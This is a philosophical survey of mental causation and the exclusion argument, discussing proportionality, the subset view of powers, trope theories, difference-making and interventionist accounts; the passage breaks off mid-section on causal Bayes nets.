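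1. When a baseball seems to shatter a window, atoms arranged baseballwise are enough to shatter it.
2. A baseball would not be identical with those atoms, because it could survive losing some of them.
3. The baseball would not be a partial cause alongside the atoms, and neither would cause the other to shatter the window.
4. So if the baseball shattered the window too, the shattering would be overdetermined.
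5. The shattering is not overdetermined, so no baseball causes it.
6. The same is true of anything else a baseball might cause, and a baseball that caused nothing would not exist.

Merricks makes an exception for conscious persons. He thinks that the features of a person's atoms do not fix whether she is conscious, so by being conscious she can cause things that her atoms do not already cause. Merricks thus defends mental causes by denying the analogy with wheels and baseballs that is usually used to defend them, but to do so he has to give up the supervenience of consciousness on a person's atoms.

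### The principle of additional causal powers

Step 4 uses "overdetermined" in an unusually weak sense. A baseball could not shatter a window without its atoms, whereas each bullet of a firing squad could kill without the others. Merricks needs to rule out any two distinct sufficient causes of the same effect that are not links in one causal chain, even if one depends on the other, and Kim's exclusion principle rules out the same thing.

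Kim's worry that overdetermination would let pain act without any physical cause applies to such cases too. Block answers it with an example in which Cain strangles Abel. Had the brothers eaten different helpings of the same foods for ten years, they would have been made of different molecules, but the strangling would still have killed Abel. So removing one set of molecules need not leave the strangling without a physical base, because another set could take its place. Holubenko replies that we can imagine removing every possible base. But if strangling supervenes on the physical, this would remove the strangling too, so it could not cause anything.

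Árnadóttir traces the confidence of Kim and Merricks to an assumption they share, the *principle of additional causal powers*. According to this principle, if an effect has a sufficient cause, any other sufficient cause at the same time must have causal powers that the first lacks in those circumstances. A baseball has no causal powers beyond those of its atoms, so the principle implies that it doesn't shatter anything.

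Merricks supports a similar thought with an example. If we have evidence that one bullet killed a man and no evidence of a second, we should not believe in a second bullet. Merricks thinks we likewise have no reason to believe in a baseball once we accept that the atoms exist. Árnadóttir replies that the bullets are separate objects, so we expect a second bullet to leave traces of its own. But if atoms compose a baseball, we should expect the baseball to leave exactly the traces that the atoms leave.

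David Lewis similarly asked why a dishpan and the plastic it consists of, if they were two things, wouldn't together weigh twice as much as either one. The answer is the same as for the statue and the lump of copper in the tub, since the dishpan and the plastic share all their matter.

Árnadóttir suspects that the principle seems plausible because people confuse it with Alexander's dictum, that to exist is to have causal powers. The dictum requires a baseball to have some causal powers, but it doesn't require any that its atoms lack.

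Merricks can also appeal to simplicity, since a theory without baseballs posits fewer things. Árnadóttir compares this to a dieter who turns down a slice of cake and accepts cake particles arranged slicewise instead. The gain in simplicity is also doubtful because Merricks still has to say which atoms shatter the window, and it is hard to pick them out without using the idea of a baseball.

Árnadóttir has the stronger argument. Merricks objects to overdetermination mainly because it makes some causes redundant, but a baseball is not redundant the way a second bullet is. Most philosophers of objects, including Merricks, agree that if atoms arranged baseballwise compose baseballs at all, they do so necessarily, in which case nobody could remove the baseball and leave the atoms as they were.

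The same defence applies to pain only if neural activity constitutes or realizes pain, so dualists cannot use it. A physicalist who thinks neural activity realizes pain can accept that pain has no additional powers, but must still say which powers it does have.

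## Mental causes as sharing the powers of their physical base

When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both he and his foot cause her discomfort. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two causes don't compete or overdetermine the effect, because his foot is part of him. Several philosophers think that pain and neural activity overlap in a similar way. They mean that properties, events or causal powers overlap, not that neurons are parts of a pain as molecules are parts of a wheel. If they are right, pain can have effects without having any powers that its physical base lacks.

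### Red, scarlet and the pigeon

A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks it. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*, since scarlet is a more specific way of being red. The target's being scarlet was enough to make Sophie peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red did nothing. This is hard to believe, because Sophie was trained to peck at red things. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Stephen Yablo concluded in 1992 that the target's red colour caused the peck and its scarlet colour did not.

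In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo treats a determinable as a kind of part. A hand is an *extensive* part of a body because it takes up some of the body's space. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is an *intensive* part of his guzzling it, because guzzling requires everything drinking requires and more. Yablo proposes that a pain is an intensive part of the brain state that realizes it. The brain state guarantees the pain, as scarlet guarantees red, but the pain could have occurred with a different brain state.

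He adds a test for choosing between candidate causes. One candidate *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. The *proportionality* principle is then that *c* causes *e* only if:

- none of *c*'s intensive parts screens *c* off from *e*, and
- *c* screens off from *e* everything of which it is an intensive part.

Roughly, a cause must be specific enough for its effect but no more specific than the effect needs. Applied to Sophie, the test gives these results:

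| Candidate cause | What would have happened otherwise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target's being coloured | Sophie would have ignored a blue target | Too general |
| The target's being red | She would have ignored a blue target but pecked a crimson one | Passes |
| The target's being scarlet | She would have pecked a crimson target | Too specific |

If the woman with the sprained ankle had felt the same pain with slightly different neurons firing, she would still have gone to the freezer. The pain therefore screens off her exact neural state. Describing the cause as "some sensation or other" would be too general, because she would not have gone there for an itch.

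Yablo thinks this defence works only if mental states do not *depend* on brain states. He agrees with the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley that if they did, they would be mere signs of what the brain was doing, so he treats talk of a "lower" level as a metaphor. This concession seems unnecessary, since a statue depends on its copper and still displaces water. But denying dependence does not threaten supervenience, which requires only that the brain state guarantee the pain.

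### Causes that fail the test

Russo (2013) objects in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation* that proportionality rules out many ordinary causes. Socrates drank hemlock and died. He would still have died if he had swallowed it another way, perhaps baked into bread, so ingesting the hemlock screens off drinking it. The same is true whenever anyone drinks hemlock, so by this standard drinking hemlock has never caused a death. Ingesting it doesn't count as the cause either, because *doing something fatal* screens off ingesting. Similarly, when Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, her throw isn't the cause if anyone else's throw would also have broken it.

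"Doing something fatal" is a questionable rival, because it describes the act by its effect. But the objection holds without it, since drinking still fails the test. Russo also points out that Yablo can't dismiss such judgments as mere common sense, because Yablo wants to save the common-sense belief that minds have effects.

A defender could make the weaker claim that proportional causes are better to cite. Drinking the hemlock would then be a cause of Socrates' death, but the woman's exact neural state would also be a cause of her walk. Proportionality would no longer answer the exclusion argument by itself, and the defender would have to rely on the simpler idea that parts and wholes don't compete.

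The test also seems to rule out, as causes, thoughts that depend on a person's surroundings. A woman who wants water and her double on Twin Earth reach for a glass in the same way, so her internal state seems to screen off her desire for water. Yablo replies that a cause fails the test only if one of its own parts screens it off. He allows that "thick" desires, which include a whole internal state of this kind, may fail, but he distinguishes them from "thin" desires, which do not include one.

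A stricter principle would rule out thin desires as well, by requiring a cause to screen off every rival and be screened off by none. Yablo uses a rough calculation to show how few causes would survive. Suppose each candidate has an even chance of screening off any given rival, and an even chance of being screened off by it. It then survives that rival with probability 1/4. If there are *n* candidates and these chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

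(1 − (1/4)<sup>*n*−1</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

This is 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five. The independence assumption is crude, but the figures make it plausible that the stricter principle would leave most effects without a cause.

He also gives cases where the explanation should include something outside the head. Suppose a contestant wins a quiz about snack food because her beliefs on the subject are mostly true. Listing the beliefs she used would be too specific, since she would have won with other questions too. The fact that her beliefs are mostly true explains her victory well, but this kind of explanation is less useful for the start of a reaching movement.

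### Is pain a determinable?

All of this assumes that pain is related to neural firing as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that pain and neural firing fail three requirements for this relation. First, determinates of the same determinable must exclude each other. A patch cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but nothing obviously prevents one body from containing two different neural states that each realize pain. Second, a property cannot be a determinate of several determinables (presumably leaving aside a series such as scarlet, red and coloured), yet one large brain state might realize both a pain and a belief about the weather. Third, the properties must form a single series from broad to narrow, as colours do, and mental and physical properties do not.

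The same paper objects that loosening the definition of a determinable until pain fits it would make the resulting account too general to compete with existing theories of how mind and body are related. *Determination and mental causation* likewise concludes that mental and physical properties don't meet the requirements, whether one identifies each mental event with a physical event or takes mental properties to be dispositions.

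These objections seem right, but they weaken the theory built on the pigeon example more than the example itself. The example still shows that one property can guarantee another without depriving it of effects, as being scarlet guarantees being red. Applying this point to mental causation requires an account of what pain shares with neural firing.

### Listing the powers

According to the subset view, which Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson defend, pain shares some of its neural base's causal powers and lacks the rest. Suppose, for simplicity, that *N* is the neural property that realizes pain in humans, *O* is the one that realizes it in octopuses, and only four powers matter:

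| Power | *N* | *O* | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: to make its bearer protect an injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *b*: to make its bearer avoid what caused the injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *c*: to produce a certain signal on an electrode in a human brain | Yes | No | No |
| *d*: to produce a certain signal on an electrode in an octopus's arm | No | Yes | No |

Pain's powers are {*a*, *b*}, while *N*'s are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and *O*'s are {*a*, *b*, *d*}. Pain is therefore not identical with either neural property, which explains how both can realize it. When the woman protects her ankle, she exercises power *a*, which belongs to both her pain and *N*. If a surgeon has put an electrode in her brain, the signal it records comes from power *c*, so *N* causes the signal but her pain doesn't.

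The subset view reverses the original whole-part comparison. The original argument compared the mind to a wheel, which is a whole, but on the subset view pain is the part and the neural property is the whole. Our confidence that wheels have effects therefore doesn't support this view. Lilian's toe is a better comparison, with pain corresponding to the foot and the neural property to Gus. We would say that Gus hurt her *by* putting his foot on her toe, so the foot has at least as good a claim as Gus to be the cause. By analogy, pain has at least as good a claim as the neural property.

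But we can point to a foot, whereas the overlap between powers needs an argument. Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, offers one:

1. If *N* realizes pain, then by the laws of nature everything that has *N* is in pain.
2. A property has a causal power just in case, by the laws of nature, everything with that property has that power.
3. Pain has the power to make its bearer cry, so everything in pain has that power.
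4. Everything that has *N* therefore has that power too, and so *N* has it.

The same reasoning applies to any other power pain has. One attraction of the argument is its second step, that powers belong primarily to people and only derivatively to their properties, just as the knife, rather than its shape, cuts the bread.

Step 3 assumes that pain has powers, so the argument does not establish this, and an epiphenomenalist would reject that step. A dualist who thinks that pains have effects could accept every step, if a law of nature ties pain to *N*, without agreeing that *N* realizes pain in the physicalist's sense. *N* might have the power to make someone cry only because it brings a separate pain with it. Sharing powers is also not enough for realization, as Baysan points out. Being both red and square has all the powers of being red, but it does not in general realize redness.

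### What the subset view costs

Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, explains why the view is attractive. If Billy and Suzy hold hands and throw a single rock that they own together, they don't overdetermine the breaking of the window. If two people drop one five-dollar bill from their joint savings into a toll machine, they haven't paid twice. If Inez García-Johnson wins a race, the García and Johnson families both have a winner, but the race has only one. Likewise, if pain and its physical base share a power in this sense, they don't overdetermine its effect.

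The subset view also seems to prove that pain has effects, because anything with some of its base's powers has powers. Bennett replies that Wilson never argues that mental properties have powers. Wilson's definition of the relation between mental and physical properties requires the mental property to have at least one power, so someone who doubts that pain does anything will deny that pain fits the definition. An answer to the exclusion argument doesn't have to prove that pain has effects, so the subset view has no advantage here over Bennett's own test for overdetermination.

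Her main objection concerns what "sharing" a power means. The subset view works only if the woman's pain and neural property have *numerically* the same power, as Billy and Suzy might share a single rock. It is not enough for pain to have fewer powers than its base. A rock has fewer powers than a phone, since it cannot make calls, but a rock and a phone thrown together can overdetermine the breaking of a window. Nor is it enough for the powers to be exactly alike. If Billy and Suzy throw two matching rocks in the same way at the same moment, each throw has the same kind of power to break the window, and the breaking is overdetermined.

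Powers must therefore be things we can count and tell apart, like "pebbles in a bucket". Wilson says her talk of powers is only shorthand for what a property contributes to bringing about effects, and that it assumes no particular theory of powers. Bennett doubts that Wilson can have both this neutrality and the neat solution, though she presents this as a challenge, not a refutation.

This is a serious challenge. Writing *a* in two columns of the table above suggested that there was one power, but the table would be the same if there were two exactly alike. Baysan's idea that powers belong to people may help, since the woman can have a single power to protect her ankle that we credit to both properties. But we would still need a reason to say that she has one such power and not two. A physicalist who thinks that being in neural state *N* is all it takes for her to be in pain has a reason,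 but a dualist doesn't. How many powers we count then seems to follow from a view about what pain is, so the count can't be used to support that view.

### Yates on the work a property does

Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, raises a different worry, about which property is causally efficacious. On his account, properties are causally efficacious by grounding dispositions. A vase is disposed to shatter when struck because of its atomic structure, so the structure grounds the disposition, which can't ground itself.

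Functionalists define pain by its causal role, and Yates argues that a property defined in this way just is a set of dispositions, such as the disposition to protect an injury. The woman has these dispositions because certain neurons are firing. The firing grounds them, and since pain consists of them, pain can't ground them as well. Pain therefore can't play the same role as its base, whether or not we list some of the same powers for both. Yates also notes that if the neural property has a physical constituent with exactly the powers of pain, nothing prevents us from identifying pain with that constituent. Doing so would make the subset view a form of reductive physicalism.

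Yates's own solution gives pain a different role. The dispositions of a mechanism depend on those of its components. A clock is disposed to keep time partly because its spring is disposed to uncoil, and the spring is disposed to uncoil because of the structure of its steel. Yates treats mental properties as dispositions of components in a psychological mechanism, and these dispositions help to ground those of the whole person. Being in pain might thus help to ground the woman's disposition to look for ice. Neural activity also grounds that disposition, but only through the pain.

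This account again treats the person as an ordinary whole with parts. It also explains why the steel does not make the spring causally redundant. Kim could still object that the steel's structure determines everything the spring will do. Yates can accept that, because the steel gives the clock its disposition only by giving the spring one. However, the account depends on functionalism, and if the feel of pain is more than a set of dispositions, the account gives that feel no causal role.

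### Ehring's classes

*Part-whole physicalism and mental causation* (Ehring, 2003) returns to treating the mental as the whole. It relies on *tropes*, which are particular instances of properties. The redness of one apple is a trope, distinct from the redness of another apple even if the two match perfectly. For Ehring, causes and effects are tropes, and a *type*, such as redness in general, is a class of tropes.

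Suppose that there have only ever been four pains, *h*₁ and *h*₂ in humans and *o*₁ and *o*₂ in octopuses. The human neural type is the class {*h*₁, *h*₂}, and the octopus type is {*o*₁, *o*₂}. Pain is the class of all four, so the two physical types compose it. Since the trope *h*₁ belongs to both pain and the human neural type, Ehring concludes that a mental type and a physical type can both be relevant to the same effect.

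The subset view and Ehring's view can describe the same facts with part and whole reversed. Pain requires less of its instances than the human neural type does, so it has more instances but guarantees fewer powers. Pain is therefore the part when we compare powers, as the subset view does, and the whole when we compare instances, as Ehring's view does.

Composition cannot be enough for relevance, though. The human neural type is also part of the class that contains *h*₁, *h*₂ and every instance of green, and nobody thinks that being "in that neural state or green" made the woman go to the freezer. The obvious way to distinguish pain from arbitrary classes like this one is that pains resemble each other. But then the resemblance explains why pain is relevant, without any appeal to parts.

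### Robb on one trope of two types

In *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, Robb (2013) also uses tropes but identifies the mental property with the physical one. He thinks "property" can mean either a type, which several objects have in common, or a trope, which gives a particular object its power to do something. A hot stove burns you because of its temperature now, not because of its temperature yesterday or temperature in general.

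Robb accepts that the *type* pain is not a neural type, because pain is multiply realized. But this doesn't show that the woman's own pain is a different trope from the firing of her neurons. The scarlet of a blanket and the crimson of a chair are both instances of red, although they resemble each other imperfectly. In the same way, one neural trope can be both a pain and a firing of human neurons, and since there is only one trope, exclusion cannot arise.

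Robb thinks that the subset view leads to the same conclusion. If all of pain's powers are among those of *N*, then, given his theory of tropes, every instance of *N* is also an instance of pain. One could object that her pain would have survived the loss of a single neuron, while that exact neural trope would not have. Robb doesn't share this intuition. He agrees that *a* pain would have remained, but thinks it is far from clear that it would have been the same one.

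Critics reply that the exclusion problem arises again for tropes. As with the soprano, we can ask whether a trope that is both mental and physical has its effects only because it is physical. Robb answers that tropes don't have further properties through which they act. A pain trope is a painful feel rather than something that has one, so we can't ask whether it acted through its feel or through something else. He adds that philosophers who say neural activity realizes or constitutes pain would face the same question, since they too could be asked whether pain acts only because of that relation.

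Robb's theory removes the puzzle about *because it hurts* for anyone who already accepts that hurting and neural firing are one trope. We can ask whether the soprano's pitch or the meaning of her words broke the glass because those are two tropes, but if hurting and neural firing are one, there is no such choice to make. Critics can reasonably ask why we should think there is only one. Robb acknowledges that several arguments for dualism, including Chalmers's zombies and Kripke's argument about pain, would refute the identity if they were sound, and he doesn't try to answer them in that paper.

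### The Macdonalds on one event with two properties

Cynthia and Graham Macdonald (2010) reach a similar result without tropes. In *Emergence and Downward Causation*, they accept Kim's account of events, but not his assumption that each event is an instance of only one property. When something is red, nothing further has to happen for it to be coloured, so they count its being red and its being coloured as one instance of two properties. They think one event can likewise be an instance of both pain and a neural property. Since that event causes the walk to the freezer, so does the instance of pain.

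Kim's diagram placed mental events above physical events. On this view, however, the properties differ in level but the events do not. As Macdonald and Macdonald put it, "At the level of instances, the world is flat", so no event has to affect another at a lower level.

Moore and Campbell (2015), in *On the Metaphysics of Mental Causation*, object that this makes too many properties efficacious. A slipper is fleecy, mauve and smelly, and it warms a foot because it is fleecy. If all its properties share a single instance, its colour and smell are as efficacious in warming the foot as its fleeciness. The Macdonalds accept this result but distinguish *efficacy*, which a property has whenever its instance causes something, from *relevance*, which also requires the property to vary systematically with some feature of the effect. Mauve slippers are no warmer than others, so the colour is irrelevant.

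Moore and Campbell present a dilemma about whether events are simple or complex. If an event is simple, all its properties are efficacious. If it has a separate component for each property, we can say that the fleeciness did the warming and the colour did not. But the hurting and the neural firing would then also be separate components, so the exclusion argument would apply to them, and the physical component would threaten to exclude the mental one.

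They also think the test for relevance admits too many properties. Suppose a scale breaks under anyone heavier than 115 kilograms, and Johnson, who weighs 170, steps on it. Weighing 170 kilograms is relevant, but so are weighing more than 169, more than 168, and so on. This seems a minor problem, since Yablo's test can rule out properties that are too specific or too general. "More than 169" is too specific, because the scale would still have broken if Johnson had weighed 120 kilograms. "More than 100" is too general, because someone who weighed 110 kilograms would have left it intact. "More than 115" passes the test.

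The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. The Macdonalds can plausibly say that the hurting was relevant because people in pain regularly look for relief, whatever their neurons are doing in detail. But the fact that the hurting shares an instance with the neural firing does little to show that it was relevant, since the slipper's colour also shares an instance with its fleeciness.

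## Mental causes as difference-makers

The Macdonalds call a property relevant when it varies systematically with the effect. Other philosophers explain causation itself through a similar idea, that a cause makes a difference to whether its effect occurs. If they are right, something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it, and a pain may make a difference to an effect even when its exact neural base does not.

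### Two conditionals

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, set out a definition from the philosopher Peter Menzies. A state *S* makes a difference to a state *T* if and only if both of these are true:

- *Presence:* if *S* held, *T* would hold.
- *Absence:* if *S* did not hold, *T* would not hold.

We test each conditional by looking at the situations most similar to the actual one. The first conditional rules out causes that are too general, and the second rules out causes that are too specific, much as Yablo's proportionality principle does. On David Lewis's account of conditionals, the first conditional is automatically true whenever *S* and *T* both occur. Menzies wants a stronger condition, so he also considers similar situations that are not actual.

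Suppose the three neurons from earlier control an arm, which moves whenever at least two of them are on. The actual state is 110, so M holds and the arm moves. If we count states as more similar when fewer neurons differ between them, the nearest alternatives to 110 are 100, 010 and 111, which each differ from it in one neuron.

| Candidate cause | Where it holds (110 and nearest alternatives) | Where it does not hold | Result |
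|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state 110 | 110: arm moves | 100 and 010: arm still; 111: arm moves | Fails *absence* |
| M (at least two neurons on) | 110 and 111: arm moves | 100 and 010: arm still | Passes |
| Neurons 1 and 2 both on | 110 and 111: arm moves | 100 and 010: arm still | Passes |

The exact state is not a difference-maker, because the arm would also have moved in state 111. M is one, even though it supervenes on the exact state, which was enough to move the arm.

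This is the kind of case Christian List and Menzies had in mind in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009). According to the exclusion principle, a higher-level property cannot cause an effect if its physical base is enough for that effect. List and Menzies argue that whether this principle is true is contingent. In some cases the higher-level cause instead excludes its own base, which philosophers call *downward exclusion*. In Menzies's example, someone intends to move her hand, and the neural state N47 realizes her intention. The intention, rather than N47, causes the movement, because without N47 a slightly different state, N48, would have realized the same intention and her hand would still have moved.

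A physical state can also exclude a mental one as the cause. Suppose we rewire the arm so that it moves only in state 110. M then fails the first conditional, because M also holds in state 111, where the arm stays still. The exact state, 110, passes both conditionals. On this account, we have to find out how a system works before we can say which level contains the cause.

### Which alternatives are nearest

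Whether the exact state makes a difference depends on the alternative 111. If neuron 3 is damaged and could not easily have switched on, the nearest alternatives to 110 are only 100 and 010. The arm does not move in either, so the exact state and M both make a difference. Menzies allows for cases like this, in which a higher-level state and its base both make a difference, but expects them to be rare.

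They may be common, because the result depends on how finely we describe the base. The last row of the table uses a looser description, in which neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 may be on or off. This state passes even if neuron 3 works perfectly. It would not pass if neuron 3 were a backup that switched on whenever neuron 2 failed, because one of the nearest alternatives would then be 101, in which the arm still moves.

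Suppose the exact pattern of firing in her brain is proposed as the cause of the woman with the sprained ankle going to the freezer. If one neuron fewer had fired, she would presumably still have been in pain and gone to the freezer, so the exact pattern is not a difference-maker. But a physiologist who says that her C-fibres fired is citing something less specific. If those fibres had not fired at all, she would probably have felt no pain and stayed on the sofa. Downward exclusion therefore rules out the exact pattern, which hardly anyone would cite as a cause, and leaves the firing of her C-fibres as a cause alongside the pain.

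One can accept List and Menzies's argument without opposing reduction. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses their argument and also holds that scientists have reduced a great many higher-level theories to physics, and that multiple realization is no obstacle to reduction.

### Is anything left for closure?

Bermúdez and Cahen object that downward exclusion conflicts with causal closure. If the intention caused the hand to move and its neural base did not, a physical event seems to have had no physical cause. They consider three replies and find none satisfactory. Menzies could accept the violation, weaken closure so that it requires only a physical state sufficient for each effect, or say that both levels usually make a difference after all. Menzies accepted that a physical effect need not have a physical difference-maker.

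The second reply seems stronger than they allow. The physiological evidence for closure is evidence that earlier physical states are enough for later ones, and in the example, N47 is still enough to move the hand. Nobody has collected evidence that every physical effect has a physical difference-maker at some particular level of detail.

Weakening closure also leaves Kim with a problem like Corry's dilemma. The exclusion principle is false if causes only have to be sufficient for their effects, as M and state 110 both are for the arm's movement. But if causes have to be difference-makers, the evidence for closure no longer guarantees that a physical cause competes with the pain.

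### Kroedel's argument

Kroedel needs only half of Menzies's definition. In *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, he assumes that an event causes a later one if the later one would not have occurred without it. He doesn't say that all causes work this way, only that this much is sufficient. His example is a headache that makes him reach for an aspirin:

1. Necessarily, he has a headache if and only if one of the headache's possible physical realizers occurs. (Strong supervenience)
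2. If none of those realizers had occurred, his hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.
3. So if he had not had the headache, his hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.
4. The movement came after the headache.
5. So the headache caused the movement.

Step 3 follows because step 1 makes "no headache" and "no realizer of a headache" true in exactly the same possible situations. Earlier defenders of mental causation often asserted conditionals like the one in step 3. This argument improves on them by deriving the conditional from supervenience and a claim about the body that nobody is likely to dispute. Step 2 can fail in rare cases, for example if a nurse would have moved the patient's hand to the aspirin anyway.

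The argument applies to nearly everything that supervenes on the physical. If beauty does, the argument implies that Helen of Troy's beauty at Sparta caused an arrowhead to move towards Achilles' heel nine years later. Kroedel finds this result interesting rather than embarrassing. It does not harm the argument, since people have long said that Helen's beauty caused the Trojan War.

Properties that share their bases raise more problems. Someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets an electric shock, because the ladder conducts electricity. Aluminium conducts both electricity and heat well, mainly because some of its electrons can move freely. The easiest way for the ladder to have conducted heat poorly would have been for it to be made of something else, such as wood, and then there would have been no shock. The argument therefore seems to imply that the ladder's conducting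 heat well was a cause of the shock.

This matters for pain because an epiphenomenalist could say that hurting is like conducting heat. We can't remove the hurting without removing the neural activity that moves the body, so the movement depends on the hurting even if the hurting doesn't cause it. Kroedel's argument answers the claim that supervenience prevents pain from making a difference, but not the suspicion that the hurting only accompanies whatever causes the movement.

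### What a dualist has to add

Dualists can't use step 1, because they hold that only laws of nature link the headache to neural activity. They must then ask whether the movement would have happened without the headache, and Lewis's way of ranking possible worlds gives them the wrong answer.

Lewis counts a world as more similar to ours if it avoids large violations of our laws, then if it matches our world exactly over a larger stretch of space and time, and only then if it avoids small violations. There are two ways to remove the headache:

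- A small violation of physical law stops the neurons from firing. The hand does not move, and history takes a different course from then on.
- A small violation of the law linking mind and brain removes only the headache. The neurons fire as usual, the hand moves, and the physical world stays exactly as it actually was.

The second world matches ours for far longer, so it is the more similar one. In that world the hand reaches for the aspirin without a headache, so the headache makes no difference to the reaching.

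Kroedel responds by treating the laws that link mind and brain as harder to break than the laws of physics, a view he calls *super-nomological dualism*. On this view, the most similar world without the headache is one in which the neurons don't fire, so the hand does not move. Zombie worlds remain possible, but they are more remote than a world where gravity briefly fails.

He recognizes that this adjustment looks ad hoc, but replies that dualists already think the mind is special, and that astrophysicists posit dark matter to save their convictions about gravity. The comparison makes the dualist's adjustment look better than it is, because dark matter leads to further predictions that astronomers can check, such as how galaxies bend light, whereas nobody could observe that one law is harder to break than another.

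The remedy also seems to work for things that plainly aren't causes. Suppose that smoke appeared at the instant a fire became hot enough to melt wax, and that the law linking the two was harder to break than any other. Without the smoke, the fire would not have been hot enough, and the wax would not have melted. But the smoke would not melt the wax however strict the law was, and it is hard to see why a stricter law should enable pain, as dualists conceive it, to move a hand.

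### Dependence without a firing squad

If the hand movement depends on both the headache and the firing of C-fibres, it has two causes. In *The Exclusion Problem*, Kroedel argues that this need not be overdetermination. He uses a test, also used by Bennett, on which two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other. If the headache had occurred without C-fibres firing, perhaps someone would have had to implant different fibres in the sufferer's brain, and the surgery might have cut the connections to the arm. The hand might then not have moved, so the test is not met.

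Kroedel acknowledges that this reply depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established, so he offers a second one. Even if the movement is overdetermined, it depends on both the headache and the C-fibres, unlike a death by firing squad, which depends on neither shot because the other would have been enough.

Sara Bernstein thinks that this lack of resemblance makes matters worse. We know what a second bullet contributes, since it comes from a second gun and doubles the force on the victim's heart. The headache's contribution is much less clear. Kroedel answers with an example of two idealized neurons, each connected to a third strongly enough to make it fire on its own. If both fire, the third fires exactly as it would have with only one, yet we readily count both as causes, so a cause need not alter its effect. But each neuron has its own connection to the third, and Bernstein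 could reply that the headache has no connection of its own.

Her worry is close to Kim's demand for production. Kim wrote that agency requires "real connectedness between cause and effect", such as a flow of energy. Like Russo, Kroedel replies that muscles contract by double prevention. The nerve signal leads to a release of calcium in the muscle, and no energy passes through that release to the contraction. Anyone who thinks that agency requires such a transfer must conclude that nobody ever acts, and Kroedel adds that this holds whether or not double prevention is really causation. This is a strong reply to the demand for energy, but it leaves open whether dependence is enough. The nerve signal and the pain both fail Kim's standard, but perhaps only one of them would fail a weaker standard.

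### Changing one thing at a time

On Woodward's account, *X* causes *Y* if an *intervention* on *X* would change *Y*. This replaces questions about similar worlds with questions about experiments. The definition of an intervention has to be strict, because many ways of changing *X* would also affect *Y* independently of *X*.

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a drug speeds recovery, so they toss a coin for each patient and give the drug to those who get heads. The toss is an intervention on taking the drug, with respect to recovery, if it meets four conditions:

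1. The toss affects whether the patient takes the drug.
2. It overrides anything else that would have decided this, such as the patient's own preference.
3. It affects recovery only through the drug.
4. It is statistically independent of other causes of recovery, such as the patient's age.

If the nurses paid more attention to patients who got heads, the third condition would fail, and faster recovery would not show that the drug worked. Woodward also requires that we can intervene on *X* while holding fixed the other relevant variables, except those through which *X* affects *Y*.

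Supervenience makes it impossible to meet these requirements. To test whether M moves the arm, we must change M while holding the neurons fixed, but state 110 guarantees M. Leaving the neurons out of the experiment doesn't help, because removing M must switch off a neuron. The neurons affect the arm, so the third condition fails, as it did with the attentive nurses.

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner concludes that on Woodward's original definitions, a property that supervenes on a distinct base does not cause any of that base's effects. He thinks scientists, not philosophers, should discover whether large-scale properties have small-scale effects, so he takes the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises rather than to accept that supervening properties are causally idle. Either Woodward's definitions are too strict, or higher-level properties are reducible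 to their bases.

### Whether to hold the base fixed

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that we should not hold a mental property's physical base fixed when testing whether the property has effects. In their view, a test of whether one thing causes another should hold fixed anything that might be a common cause of both, and a property's base is not a common cause of the property and its effects. The temperature of a gas, for example, cannot change while every molecule keeps moving exactly as before, but this does not show that temperature has no effect on pressure.

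This is surely right about temperature. Baumgartner points out that Woodward's definitions made no exception for supervenience bases, so anyone who agrees with Shapiro and Sober has to change them.

Woodward made two changes. One was the condition of independent fixability, which keeps a property and its base out of the same set of variables. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, argue that this is not enough, because the problem returns even if the two never appear together:

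1. Suppose that a mental variable M causes an effect E. Then some intervention on M would change E.
2. M cannot change unless its base P changes. So the same procedure also changes P, and by putting P in M's place we find that P causes E.
3. By the same reasoning, the intervention causes a change in P as well as in M.
4. The intervention therefore reaches E by a route through P that does not go through M.
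5. An intervention on M may not have such a route. So it was not an intervention on M, which contradicts step 1.

This argument does not rely on closure or overdetermination, so it threatens non-reductive physicalists and also any dualist who accepts strict supervenience. But it is not specific to minds. If M is the temperature of a gas and P is the motion of its molecules, the same steps apply, unless the temperature is identical with some feature of that motion.

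Woodward's other change, proposed in 2015, addresses this argument by allowing an intervention on M to change M's base as well and to affect E through that base. M then passes the test, because switching off neuron 1 in state 110 removes M and stops the arm.

According to Gebharter and Sekatskaya, Baumgartner replied in 2018 that we cannot learn from such an experiment what stopped the arm, because the result would be the same whether the cause was M's absence, the change in the neurons, or both. We can show that smoke doesn't melt the wax by blowing the smoke away and watching the wax keep melting. But if pain supervenes on neural activity, no experimenter can remove the pain and leave the neurons as they were.

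How much this matters depends on what pain is. If pain consists in neural activity, Baumgartner's three hypotheses do not really compete, just as we need not choose between the heat of a gas and the motion of its molecules as the cause of a rise in pressure. If pain is a separate product of neural activity, the hypotheses do compete, and pain would count as a cause under Woodward's revised test even if it had no effects. The test is therefore sensible for people who have already ruled out the view that pain is a mere by-product of neural activity.

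### Causal graphs

Statisticians and computer scientists often represent causes as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Such a graph, together with the probabilities of the variables' values, is a *causal Bayes net*. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, explain two rules for drawing one:

- *Causal Markov condition:* once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, nothing else tells us more about it, except its own effects.
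- *Causal minimality condition:* the graph contains no arrow that we could delete without breaking the first rule.

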